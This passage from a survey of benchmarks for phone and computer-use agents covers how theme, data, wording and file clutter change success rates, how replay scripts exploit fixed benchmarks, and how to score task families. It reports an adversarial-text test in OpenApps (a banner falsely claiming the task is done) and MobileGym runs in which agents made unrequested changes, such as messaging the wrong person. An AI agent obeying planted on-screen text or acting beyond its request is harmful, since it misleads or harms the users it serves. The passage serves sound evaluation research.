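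Scores are lower without such rules. Wang and colleagues removed the task-specific guidance from M3A's prompt, improved other parts of the prompt, and ran the agent on Claude Opus 4.8. This version scored 77.6%, compared with 30.6% for the original M3A on GPT-4 Turbo. Their own system, which builds up notes on how the apps behave as it works, scored 81.9% on Claude Opus 4.8.

### MobileGym

AndroidWorld only uses apps that need no login and keep their data on the phone. This excludes most of what people do on phones, because a payment or shopping app keeps balances and orders on company servers that a tester can neither read nor reset. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses imitation apps on a simulated phone that runs in a web browser. It has 28 apps, 12 of them modelled on everyday ones such as WeChat, Alipay and Spotify. The simulator can set, copy or compare everything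 an agent can change, and an agent can make a large payment without moving real money.

MobileGym's 416 templates are split into 256 for testing and 160 for training. Instances of a template differ in the wording of the request, the values in its blanks, and the data in the apps, such as contacts or past orders. These variations produce more than 27,000 distinct instances, not counting templates with continuous ranges, which can produce an unlimited number. Wording varies least because only the harder tasks have alternative wordings, usually two or three.

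Wu and colleagues also tried to make the checks more reliable. When a task requires an answer, the agent enters it in a form with a separate field for each item. A number field holds just 34, whereas a text comparison might accept "34°C" and reject "34 degrees". Automated tests run each check on successful, failed and partly completed runs, and a developer then carries out every task by hand. About a fifth of one recent batch of tasks needed further correction after human review. The procedure covers only the values that somebody tried, so a rarely drawn value could still cause an error.

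Comparing the phone's state before and after each run reveals changes the task didn't call for, such as a message sent to the wrong person. Between 4.7% and 14.5% of runs had such side effects, depending on the agent. AndroidWorld has no comparable check of the whole phone.

Nine agents scored between 9.4% and 58.8%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. The researchers ran the open models four times with freshly drawn values, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points. They ran two of the three commercial models on only one draw because of the cost.

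### What stays the same when the blanks change

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* classifies AndroidWorld as varying only the task instance. The seed changes the stored data and the request together, so the benchmark doesn't test one while holding the other constant. It doesn't systematically vary the visual theme either. MobileGym adds wording and stored data as separate sources of variation, but its instances share the same 28 apps.

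Changing the random seed in AndroidWorld produces only new instances of the same templates, so researchers who train agents on these tasks have to specify what is new in a test. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) describes a version of AndroidWorld that separates new instances of familiar templates, new templates, and new apps.

Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, tested agents on AndroidWorld tasks in other apps that do the same job, keeping the requests, values and success conditions the same. Each app needed its own check because each stores an alarm or an event differently, and a person confirmed that every combination of task and app was possible. On these templates, 13 agents averaged 46.0% in the original apps and 32.7% in the others.

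The drop may have occurred because agents know the original apps, which have been part of a public benchmark since 2024, or because the other apps are harder to use. Tran and colleagues also wrote new templates, and success on those fell by a similar amount, from 45.2% to 31.4%. This makes it unlikely that the agents had merely learned the old tasks, but they could still have learned the old apps. Success also varied widely among the new apps, which suggests that app design accounts for at least part of the drop. Running AndroidWorld on a thousand seeds would not have revealed the drop, because changing the seed never moves a task to another app.

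## OpenApps and WorkWorlds, where the task stays fixed and its surroundings change

In AndroidWorld, the request and the phone's stored data change together. Two later projects kept the request fixed and changed only its surroundings. OpenApps varies how a set of small apps look and what text they contain, while WorkWorlds varies how many irrelevant files surround the ones an agent needs.

### Six apps in editable files

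*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a to-do list, calendar, messenger, map, code editor and shop that run in a web browser. Text files define everything about these apps, from the colour of a button to the events in the calendar. According to Facebook Research's *Building Blocks for Digital Agents Research*, a tester can switch on a ready-made variation with one setting or override a single value, such as the title of the to-do list. Each copy needs less than 10 MB of memory, so one ordinary computer can run many versions at once.

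The 15 tasks each take only a few steps. Examples include adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, saving a place on the map and forwarding a message. The success check compares the complete state of the apps with the state the task should produce, so an agent that adds "buy milk" but also deletes another item fails.

The apps had eight versions: the default and seven changes to it, each applied to all six apps at once. Three changed the appearance: a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a font that imitates brush writing. The other four changed the text: German instead of English, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, and adversarial text such as a banner with the message that the task is complete. All seven were outcome-preserving, because the correct final state stayed the same. The researchers didn't weight them by how often users meet each one.

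Ullrich and colleagues ran more than 10,000 tests on seven agents, by their count. Their detailed results name six models, all of them old by late 2026: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o, UI-TARS-1.5 (a model specialised in operating screens), and the smaller open models Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6. The seventh agent may be GPT-4o working from screenshots alone, as UI-TARS always did. The other models normally also received a text list of the elements on the page.

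### Spread within a version and across versions

Ullrich and colleagues measured reliability by the standard deviation of the results, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. For an agent that passes a share p of its runs, this equals √(p(1 − p)). If an agent passes 90% of runs in the default version and 10% in the dark theme, the standard deviation is 0.3 in each. Over equal numbers of runs in both versions, the agent passes 50% and the standard deviation is 0.5. A tester who used only one version would miss the difference in pass rates.

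For Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, the spread across all versions was more than twice the spread within a single version. When each version gets the same number of runs, the average spread within versions can never exceed the overall spread, so only the size of the gap is informative, and chance widens it when there are few runs. Interpreting the spread also requires the success rate, because an agent that always fails has a spread of zero.

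### Different models, different weak points

The average success rates over all tasks show more directly which change affected which model:

| Version | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | UI-TARS | Kimi-VL | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 75% | 78% | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Black and white | 77% | 82% | 42% | 29% | 5% |
| Brush font | 76% | 84% | 43% | 23% | 3% |
| Dark theme | 69% | 81% | 5% | 12% | 5% |
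| German text | 82% | 79% | 42% | 2% | 2% |
| Long descriptions | 78% | 82% | 19% | 12% | 14% |
| Misleading descriptions | 75% | 79% | 23% | 7% | 23% |
| Adversarial text | 75% | 81% | 23% | 2% | 10% |

UI-TARS almost always failed with the dark theme but did as well in German as in English. Kimi-VL did worst with German and adversarial text, so a developer who had tested only UI-TARS might have wrongly dropped the German version as harmless. GPT-4o did slightly better in every altered version than in the default one. Qwen2.5-VL's success rate nearly tripled with misleading descriptions, partly because it passed one task, opening a given page, in every run instead of 6% of them. LLaVA's success rate never exceeded 4%.

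The study's best-known figure is the fall in Kimi-VL's success rate from 63% to 4% between the version where it did best and the one where it did worst. That calculation leaves out the tasks Kimi-VL failed in every version, apparently about half of the 15. Over all tasks, the rate falls from 29% to 2%. Either way, the model lost more than nine-tenths of its successes.

The stronger models also varied widely on single tasks. Ullrich and colleagues report that Claude 4 Sonnet's success at sending a message ranged from 75% to 20%, but the task was to forward a message someone else had sent, and the full range is wider. The model passed 100% of runs with long descriptions, 75% with German text, 22% in the default version and 20% in the dark theme. The default score was almost as low as the dark theme's, so the dark theme can hardly have caused the low score. It is unclear why German text and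 long descriptions would help. Each percentage comes from few runs, and a later section covers how much of the variation could be chance.

### Loops and wrong turns

The version also affected how agents behaved during a run. Ullrich and colleagues counted loops, in which an agent repeats the same action or sequence of actions. Failed runs averaged 1.5 loops, compared with 0.2 for successful runs. UI-TARS averaged about 1.2 loops per run in the default version and about 2.2 in the dark theme.

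Invalid actions are commands the browser can't carry out, for example because they refer to a button that doesn't exist. Kimi-VL averaged 0.01 invalid actions per run in the default version and 0.21 with adversarial text. UI-TARS averaged 2.1 by default, 2.6 with adversarial text and only 0.7 in the dark theme, where it performed worst. Its most common invalid commands included "finished", so the low figure may mean that it seldom got far enough to try to stop.

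Agents also opened apps unrelated to the task. Qwen2.5-VL did this in 3% of runs in the default version and 45% with adversarial text (excluding the page-opening task), even though its overall success rate rose from 8% to 10%. The success check does not count these extra steps, but they add time and expense.

### One change at a time

Four kinds of appearance and five kinds of text, counting the defaults, make 20 combinations. Changing one factor at a time covers eight of them. Ullrich and colleagues name this partial coverage as a limitation, along with the simplicity of the tasks.

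Ullrich and colleagues did test a few combinations of changes with three agents. GPT-4o with the text list passed every run, whatever the theme or language. Without the list, it passed 11% of runs in five of six conditions and none when the apps mixed English and German. UI-TARS passed 75% with German text and 67% with the mixture. They take these drops as evidence that changes can interact, but 11% is probably one success in nine runs. UI-TARS passed no runs in the dark theme and 11% in the dark theme with German text, so that combination was no worse than the theme alone.

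Screen resolution provides much stronger evidence of an interaction. At 1920 × 1080, UI-TARS passed 6% of runs in the dark theme and 69% in the default theme. At 1280 × 720, it passed 61% in the dark theme and 63% in the default. (The default rates are higher than the 41% in the table, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.) Ullrich and colleagues suggest that low contrast made the dark theme difficult, but the colours were the same at both resolutions, so contrast can't be the whole explanation. Varying only the theme would have shown a large effect or almost none, depending on the resolution. The next section covers DigiWorld, which applies the same idea on a much larger scale.

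On ten harder tasks, such as looking up an event, messaging its title to a friend and adding a related to-do item, GPT-4o got at least one step right in 67% of runs but earned only 22% of the available credit. OpenApps tested these tasks only in the default version, so its results can't show whether changes in appearance reduce performance more on long tasks, where the agent has more chances to go wrong.

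### Appearance and newer models

Newer models may depend less on appearance. In *Affora*, Gao (2026) tested two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, on five kinds of on-screen control in sixteen visual themes. Agents that read the page's underlying structure succeeded in 99.5% of runs with both the themed controls and the browser's plain ones. Agents that worked from pixels succeeded in 92% of runs with themed controls and 94% with plain ones. Extreme themes combined with different layouts caused no failures.

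The way programmers built the controls mattered more. Gao gave agents the same tasks with 60 components, written either in plain HTML, the basic language of web pages, or with one of eight popular code libraries. The success rate was 91% with plain HTML and between 68% and 87% with the libraries. Some libraries reveal a menu's choices only after a click, or don't record in the page's structure whether a switch is on. An agent that reads the structure then lacks information it needs, even if a person may see little difference.

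Gao's tasks were short and each theme left the page structure intact, so the result doesn't rule out problems in a complete app. *RealGUINoise* (2026) did find that visual disturbances lowered four agents' success by 6.2% to 12.5%, although at least two of them date from 2023 and 2024.

### The same request on ten users' phones

Stored records are a third factor, separate from appearance and descriptive text. Two people can use the same app in the same theme and language but have different songs, chats and payments in it. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, created ten such users in MobileGym's simulated phone. They took each user's interests from a written profile and filled the apps with matching content, usually in lists of 20 items. The apps' layout and workings stayed the same.

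Six agents, all built on fairly small open models, succeeded in 50% of runs on average. But each agent completed only 17% to 26% of the 120 tasks for all ten users. This figure would be around 50% if success depended only on the task, and about 0.1% if every run were an independent coin toss. The results lie in between, so some tasks were reliably easy, while the agents completed many others for only some users. Random variation between runs also lowers the figure.

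In half of the tasks, the target and the request were the same for every user, but average success still differed by 6.9 percentage points between the users with the highest and lowest averages. In the other half, the target came from the user's own content and the gap was 13.6 points. A typical error was to open a post with a similar title before scrolling far enough to see the right one. Park and colleagues kept the lists about equally long for all users, so these differences come mainly from which items surrounded the target. WorkWorlds changes the number of surrounding items.

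### A company built before the task

Benchmarks for office work usually start with a task, and an expert then collects the files needed to do it. An employee, by contrast, has to find those files among everything else the company has stored. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured how much this search matters. They used data donated by a real pharmaceutical company to build a fictional one called PharmaCo. Three settings determine what an agent can see: the version of the company's materials, the date, and the employee's position with its permissions. They fixed all three before introducing a task.

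Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, turned real events from the company's history into eight tasks, including an audit of a supplier's change and a reply to a regulator. Graders judged the resulting documents against 72 criteria in all. For each task, each expert also picked between 7 and 11 files that they considered necessary, as a benchmark designer would. Employees in two of the positions could see 775 files, so the selections for tasks set in those positions were about 1% of the files available.

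Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol then did every task both with all the files the employee could see and, separately, with each expert's selection. Half of the 192 runs used the full set. The request, criteria and computing budget stayed the same. Hua and Lian also recorded whether the agent had read the evidence for each criterion. Seeing a file's name in search results didn't count as reading the file.

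| | All visible files | Experts' selections |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Necessary evidence read | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed once the evidence had been read | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Failures without reading the evidence | 175 of 864 | 63 of 864 |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |

The selections raised the pass rate by 8.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 15.6, which is wide because there are only eight tasks. They also raised the rate at which agents found the evidence by 17.6 points, which seems to account for the whole effect. With all the files, agents passed 84% of criteria when they had read the evidence and 23% when they hadn't. If they had kept those rates but found the evidence as often as they did with the selections, they would have passed about 78%, slightly above the actual pass rate with the selections.

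This suggests that the extra files hurt performance by making the evidence harder to find, and did little to confuse an agent that had found it. Hua and Lian contrast this with earlier studies in which irrelevant text made models worse even when they had the information they needed. However, the evidence that agents find among 775 files may belong to the easier criteria, which would raise the 84% and could mask some confusion.

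Other tests with large document collections suggest the same. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) identifies recalling deeply buried information and combining information from several files as main bottlenecks. In *AGORA* (2026), nearly all models failed mostly because they skipped a required document, took the wrong value from the right one, or ignored part of the request.

Removing files made one PharmaCo task, "validation defense", harder rather than easier. Agents passed 78.7% of criteria with all the files but 65.7% with the selections, even though they found the evidence equally often in both conditions. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that helped to make sense of the evidence.

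The surroundings also changed the gap between agents. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points when the agents had all the files, but by only 7.7 when they had the selections. Hua and Lian attribute much of the larger lead to skill at finding evidence, which a ready-made selection hardly tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three agents, also graded most of the criteria. That matters less for the comparison between conditions, because each agent is compared only with itself. Human experts agreed with 93.8% of a sample of the grades.

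### Two experts, two selections

On the same task, the pass rate differed by an average of 6.6 percentage points between the two experts' file selections, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 9.2. Hua and Lian note that this is about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. They recommend that benchmark builders report how they chose the files and, if possible, repeat the test with files chosen by someone else.

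The average difference of 6.6 points is weak evidence that the choice of expert mattered, though. In three of the eight tasks, both experts picked exactly the same files. One of these, the shelf-life assessment, had the largest difference, 66.7% with the first expert's files and 80% with the second's, which only chance can explain. An average of absolute differences is also above zero whenever any scores differ, so an interval that excludes zero doesn't establish an effect. If every criterion were an independent draw at its task's average pass rate, two identical selections would differ by about 6.6 points on average by chance. This is a rough comparison because criteria graded in the same run aren't independent, but it suggests that chance could account for most of the difference.

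A mistake that Hua and Lian caught before the runs is better evidence that selections matter. For the reply to the regulator, the second expert had left out one file, an excerpt that all 14 criteria depended on, so the selection did not contain enough evidence for any of them.

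## DigiWorld and the checking of three million test configurations

OpenApps and WorkWorlds mostly changed one part of an agent's surroundings at a time. DigiWorld, a set of imitation phone apps, varies the values in the request, the stored data, the theme and the starting screen in almost any combination. D'Oro and colleagues at Meta present it in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (May 2026). The paper begins with an experiment on benchmarks where nothing varies.

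### A script that never looks at the screen

D'Oro and colleagues ran a strong model on a benchmark and saved the actions from one successful run of each task in a script of about 1 MB. Given a task, the script repeats the recorded taps, clicks and typing in the same order. It never receives a screenshot, so it can't react to anything that happens. The researchers tried this on OSWorld, which has 369 fixed desktop tasks, on the phone benchmark MobileWorld, and on DigiWorld.

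| | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplied the recordings | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| The model's success rate | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| The script's success rate | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

On OSWorld the script roughly matched the model, with a difference of half a percentage point, or about two tasks. On MobileWorld it succeeded on about eight more tasks than the model. On DigiWorld it failed to reproduce 85% of the model's successes.

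*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 201 tasks in 20 apps, where each task starts from a saved snapshot of the phone. The replay test used only 96 of these tasks. Of the 105 left out, 40 call outside online services that the Meta researchers could not access. Another 57 need social-network or workplace-chat servers that were unstable on the researchers' machines, and eight shopping tasks failed for every model, apparently because of a fault in the app. Tasks that depend on servers are probably less repeatable than the rest, so the script might have done worse on the full set.

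Replay can also succeed without a skill that MobileWorld was meant to test. In about a fifth of the tasks, Kong and colleagues leave out a necessary detail, such as an email address, and the agent has to ask a simulated user for it. A recording of a successful run already contains that detail, so replaying it doesn't depend on the user's answer.

According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), the best model originally passed 12% of OSWorld tasks and people passed 72%, but by July 2026 leading agents were above 85% on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified. In the replay experiment, the model that supplied the recordings did look at the screen. The experiment establishes that a memorised run would pass, so we can't tell from the score whether an agent remembered a solution or worked it out. It doesn't establish how much of the rise in scores comes from memorisation.

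### Why repeating a success works

If the software always starts in the same state and always responds in the same way, the same actions lead to the same result. The script therefore passes a task whenever at least one recorded attempt passed. Suppose the model passes a task with probability p and the researchers record k independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the script's chance of passing is

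1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the model passes a task 30% of the time (p = 0.3) and makes five attempts (k = 5), the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the script passes about 83% of the time. Even a task that the model passes 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of yielding a usable recording in 300 attempts.

Over a whole benchmark, the script's advantage depends on how consistent the model is. If the model always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half, extra recordings add nothing and the script also scores 50%. If the model has a 50% chance of passing each task, five attempts per task give the script an expected score of 97%. D'Oro and colleagues don't state how many attempts they recorded. With one attempt per task, the script should score the same as the model on average. With two attempts, and a 32.7% chance of passing each MobileWorld task, it would have reached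 55%. It scored 41.5%, which suggests that Gemini 3 Pro passed some tasks fairly reliably and almost never passed others, or that some recordings failed when replayed.

Desktop software seems repeatable enough for the formula to hold approximately. In *Interactive Reward Agent*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) replayed 327 recorded action sequences three times each on virtual machines, using tasks partly from OSWorld. All but six of the sequences ended in a stable final state.

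The same formula defines pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which some researchers report as a measure of ability. D'Oro and colleagues conclude that on a fixed benchmark, pass@k measures memorisation rather than capability. The two numbers are equal, but the conclusion is too strong, because the model had to find the successful run itself before anyone could record it.

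Their practical objection is more convincing. Researchers designed pass@k for code generation, where a programmer can test several candidate programs and throw away those that fail. An agent that fails in a payment app may already have sent money to the wrong person. If p = 0.3, the chance that at least one of five attempts works is 83%, but a user who makes one request still has a 30% chance of getting the right result.

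### Fifteen apps and four kinds of variation

The Meta researchers wrote DigiWorld's 15 Android apps themselves. The apps include email, banking, payments, three kinds of shopping, music, food delivery and smart-home control. They have 387 task templates, of which 304 are for single-app tasks and 83 are for longer, multi-step tasks. In 237 templates the agent has to change something, and in 150 it has to find and report information. Filling in the blanks in the templates gives more than 4,300 instances, or about 11 per template.

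A configuration combines an instance with a data profile, a theme and a starting state, and each app has about ten of each:

- A data profile is a complete set of stored records. One user may have three contacts and another fifty.
- A theme sets colours, fonts and how tightly the layout is packed, so it can move buttons as well as recolour them.
- A starting state determines which screen the agent sees first, such as the home screen or the settings page.

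If every instance worked with every profile, theme and starting state, there would be about 4,300 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 4.3 million configurations. D'Oro and colleagues report over 3.2 million. Their total is lower at least partly because their checks reject some combinations.

Before a run, code loads the chosen profile into the phone emulator and adds any records the instance needs. The agent then receives screenshots and acts by tapping, typing and scrolling. Afterwards, database queries compare the app's final data with its initial data. If the task was a question, the success check computes the answer from the database and accepts it in various number and date formats.

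### Three checks on a money transfer

Nobody could inspect 3.2 million configurations by hand, so automatic checks run before any agent is tested. In a talk of the same title, D'Oro compared this checking to a compiler, which translates source code and rejects code with certain errors. The template "Send {amount} to {recipient}" illustrates all three checks.

The coherence check makes sure records refer to things that exist. Suppose an instance of the transfer task adds an earlier payment to the user's history. Each profile belongs to a different user, so the developer writes a placeholder such as `current_user_id` instead of a fixed user number, and code looks up the right value in the profile's database. Another placeholder, `middle_transaction_time`, gives a time halfway through the existing transactions, so that the added record doesn't always appear at the top of the list. In the payment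 app, `safe_amount` gives a sum below the wallet's balance.

Placeholders also make one instance produce different tasks. "Find the most recent transaction" has a different answer in each profile.

The feasibility check then tests each instance against each profile. A transfer requires a wallet balance of at least the amount to be sent, so a profile with $120 is compatible with "Send $50 to Alice" but not with "Send $200 to Bob". Other constraints set a minimum number of records, such as two completed transactions, or a maximum. If the app limits saved addresses, a task that adds one may need a profile with fewer than three.

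A developer may forget to write such a constraint, so the system derives some of them from the placeholders. In the smart-home app, a record containing `first_room_id` must refer to a room, so the system requires the profile to have at least one. If a record in the payment app needed an existing contact, the same rule would exclude profiles without contacts. The software infers these conditions from the way the test data were written, whereas in the car-and-truck example an engineer had to notice that the truck must be ahead of the car.

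The triviality check runs the success check on the initial data, before the agent acts. If the profile already contains the $50 payment to Alice that the success check looks for, an agent could pass by doing nothing, so the system excludes that profile.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately still passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a ticket for a refund. If the ticket is non-refundable, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. A triviality filter would remove this task, although refusing is part of the job. A benchmark builder could keep it by also checking what the agent told the customer.

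### What "verified" covers

The feasibility and triviality checks cover about 43,000 pairs of an instance and a data profile. The "3.2 million verified configurations" are roughly 32,000 accepted pairs, each in about 100 combinations of theme and starting state. As D'Oro and colleagues describe them, the two checks don't examine these combinations separately, so a theme that made a button unreadable would pass. Some starting states may also already complete a task, since one task is to show the contacts list and at least one app can open on its contacts screen.

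The checks also cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. If the payment app had a daily transfer limit but no one had written a constraint for it, a $200 transfer from a wallet with enough money would pass the feasibility check even if it exceeded the limit. A driving simulator without a parameter for road grip has a similar gap.

The three checks also do not test whether a success check rejects correct work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models judged every run, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The researchers found that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%).

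Seven of the 23 wrong verdicts came from broken tasks. One OSWorld task, for instance, concerned the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. DigiWorld's feasibility check is meant to catch such tasks. In the other 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the success check didn't recognise it, as when WebArena failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. A tester finds these errors by running the success check on work known to be correct, as MobileGym's builders did.

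### Why the script fails on DigiWorld

The script's few successes on DigiWorld were on simple navigation tasks, such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place. It failed almost every task that involved searching or filtering. A different profile can move the right item down a list, and a different theme can move the button that opens it. The experiment varied everything at once, so it can't show which change stopped the script most often.

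Researchers who trained programs to play Atari games met the same problem years earlier. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a program called the Brute, which searched for good sequences of actions and repeated the best one so far. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had beaten the best learning program of the time in 45 of 55 games. The researchers then changed the games so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of using the new one. In Asterix, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308, while that of DQN, a program that had learned to respond to the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

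The 2017 paper describes random starting positions as a weaker remedy, because the game is still predictable after the start and programs like the Brute still do well. DigiWorld relies on varied starts, and the app responds predictably once a run has begun, so a program that recognised the configuration and had a recording for it would pass. DigiWorld guards against this by having far more configurations than anyone is likely to record.

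The result also applies only to blind repetition. An agent could still benefit from hand-written notes on how the 15 apps work, as some agents do on AndroidWorld. Random values protect a benchmark only if the tester draws new ones. Rawles and colleagues used seed 30 for AndroidWorld's headline results. If every tester used that seed, AndroidWorld would in effect be a list of fixed tasks, and a recording made on seed 30 should mostly work.

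### Measuring the effect of one change

DigiWorld's structure lets researchers isolate one kind of variation. They take two configurations that are identical except for, say, the theme, and subtract one success rate from the other. Suppose an agent sends $50 to Alice in 14 of 20 runs in the light theme and 11 of 20 in the dark theme, with the same data and starting screen. The success rates are 0.70 and 0.55, so the shift is 0.15. D'Oro and colleagues ignore the direction of each shift and average the sizes over all such pairs. For Claude Opus 4.6 the averages were:

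| What differs within the pair | Average over the 15 apps | Smallest app average | Largest app average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance values | 0.186 | 0.083 (Auction) | 0.346 (Video) |
| Data profile | 0.171 | 0.073 (QwikShop) | 0.300 (Video) |
| Theme | 0.161 | 0.051 (QwikShop) | 0.308 (Video) |
| Starting state | 0.144 | 0.061 (QwikShop) | 0.246 (Transit) |

For the three main models tested, which also included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the averages for each kind of change were between 0.09 and 0.21.

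Instance values caused the largest shift in 11 of the 15 apps. This is unsurprising, since new values create a different task, and some amounts or items are harder to enter or find. A new data profile can also change the correct answer. The theme and the starting state normally don't change the correct result, so a user would expect them to make no difference. In his talk, D'Oro described the models' robustness to these variations as pretty bad in the worst cases.

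The average shift counts rises and falls equally, so a shift of 0.161 doesn't mean that changing the theme lowers the success rate by 16 percentage points. The shift could be this large even if the average success rate were the same in every theme. It therefore doesn't contradict Gao's finding that themed controls lowered the average success rate of newer models by only about two points. As with the experts' file selections in WorkWorlds, chance also adds to every figure in the table, by an amount estimated in a later section.

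The shift varied more between apps than between kinds of change. Averaged over all four kinds of change, it was about 0.30 in the video app and 0.07 in QwikShop, one of the shopping apps. Difficulty may partly explain this, because if an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails in an app, its results can't shift much. A developer who tested only QwikShop would conclude that the agent was quite stable, whichever factor they varied.

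### Rating other benchmarks by DigiWorld's principles

DigiWorld follows five design principles, which D'Oro and colleagues abbreviate as PRISM:

- Privileged verification: the success check reads the software's internal data and doesn't rely on a model's opinion of the screenshots.
- Realistic environments: the apps look and behave like real ones.
- Integrity-checked configurations: automatic checks establish that every configuration is coherent, possible and not already done.
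- Sandboxed execution: the test needs no outside services and can be reset exactly.
- Multifactorial variability: at least two factors, such as data and appearance, vary independently.

The researchers rated ten other benchmarks on each principle and gave none of them full marks on all five. Their ratings for the main ones discussed so far were:

| | Privileged | Realistic | Integrity | Sandboxed | Multifactorial |
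|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Full | Full | Partial | Full | Partial |
| OSWorld | Full | Full | Partial | Full | None |
| MobileWorld | Full | Full | Partial | Full | None |
| WorkArena | Full | Full | None | None | Partial |
| OpenApps | Full | Partial | None | Full | Full |
| DigiWorld | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

A benchmark tends to do well on criteria written by its own designers, and the integrity criterion closely matches DigiWorld's software. Full marks require an automated process that checks every configuration in advance. This makes sense for millions of configurations, but less sense for a list short enough to check by hand. OpenApps got no credit, although one person could work through the 120 combinations in its main experiment (15 tasks in eight versions).

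In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the ratings also didn't predict which benchmarks contain more errors. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failed runs from WorkArena, which has the lowest integrity rating, but ten among 57 from OSWorld, which has a partial one. Only two of those ten came from broken tasks, which the integrity criterion covers. With only 24 runs checked, WorkArena's true rate of wrong verdicts could still be as high as about 14%.

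The audit better supports the sandboxing principle. AssistantBench, where agents search the live web, had five broken tasks among 23 failed runs. The causes included search engines that no longer worked and tests meant to block bots.

Some individual ratings are hard to defend by the researchers' own criteria. Their scheme gives only partial credit for realism to "purpose-built" apps that aren't clones of real products, which is why OpenApps lost marks. But an appendix to the same paper also calls DigiWorld's apps purpose-built. DigiWorld's apps are more elaborate than those of OpenApps, with 58 templates in one shopping app alone, and may count as close copies of real products. The researchers report no comparison with real products that would show whether they do.

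Full marks for sandboxing is also too generous a rating for MobileWorld, a rival benchmark. The researchers had to leave out 40 of its tasks because those need outside services, and some of the 96 they kept need the live internet. AndroidWorld's partial mark for variability seems fair, since its seed changes the request and the stored data together.

### The cost of variation

A full DigiWorld evaluation is expensive because a template has more than 8,000 configurations on average, while each OSWorld task has one. D'Oro and colleagues call the extra expense "the price of meaningful evaluation" and limit it by sampling configurations at random. They report 20 runs for each of 387 templates, or 7,740 runs per model, which takes a few hours on many machines in parallel. Elsewhere they describe about 19,500 configurations across three models, or about 6,500 per model. Each configuration was apparently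 run three times, which would be about 19,500 runs per model. They don't report the cost in money.

By either count, the tests covered less than 1% of the 3.2 million configurations. As with randomly drawn cut-ins, this low coverage matters little for estimating the average success rate but more for finding rare failures.

The researchers' defence is stronger than their comparison of 8,000 with one suggests, because 20 runs in 20 different configurations use about the same resources as 20 runs in a single configuration. The repeated runs give a precise success rate for one user's data in one theme, which few people need to know. Matched pairs do require more runs, since each side needs enough of its own.

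In his talk, D'Oro compared the expense with the cost of a wrong decision. If a company runs a million tasks a month and chooses an agent that is four percentage points worse, it gets 40,000 more errors a month. At $12 per error, that costs $480,000 a month. The figures are invented, and someone who runs a few hundred tasks a month would reach a different answer.

Much of the work comes before the first run. The team had to write 15 apps, with their profiles, themes and success checks, and these cover only Android phones. D'Oro and colleagues expect that desktop and web versions would each need considerable engineering, including their own methods for resetting the software and verifying the outcome.

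## Scoring a whole family of tasks in ServiceNow, AppWorld and METR tests

When a template has many instances, a benchmark needs a rule for combining their results into a score. A plain average gives a score of 90% to an agent that handles nine refunds out of ten, although a company that wants to leave refunds to the agent may care more about the one it gets wrong. The average also gives more weight to templates with more instances. Researchers at ServiceNow and the team behind AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, therefore also report how often an agent succeeds on every instance of a template. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps the average but gives less weight to each task in a large family.

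### Success on every attempt

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to be right every time. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 3, it is 56/120, or 47%. Simply cubing 0.8 would give 51%, which is too high on average.

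In τ-bench, the k attempts repeat one instance, with the same customer instructions and database. Only the random choices of the two language models playing the agent and the customer vary. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have succeeded consistently on some tasks.

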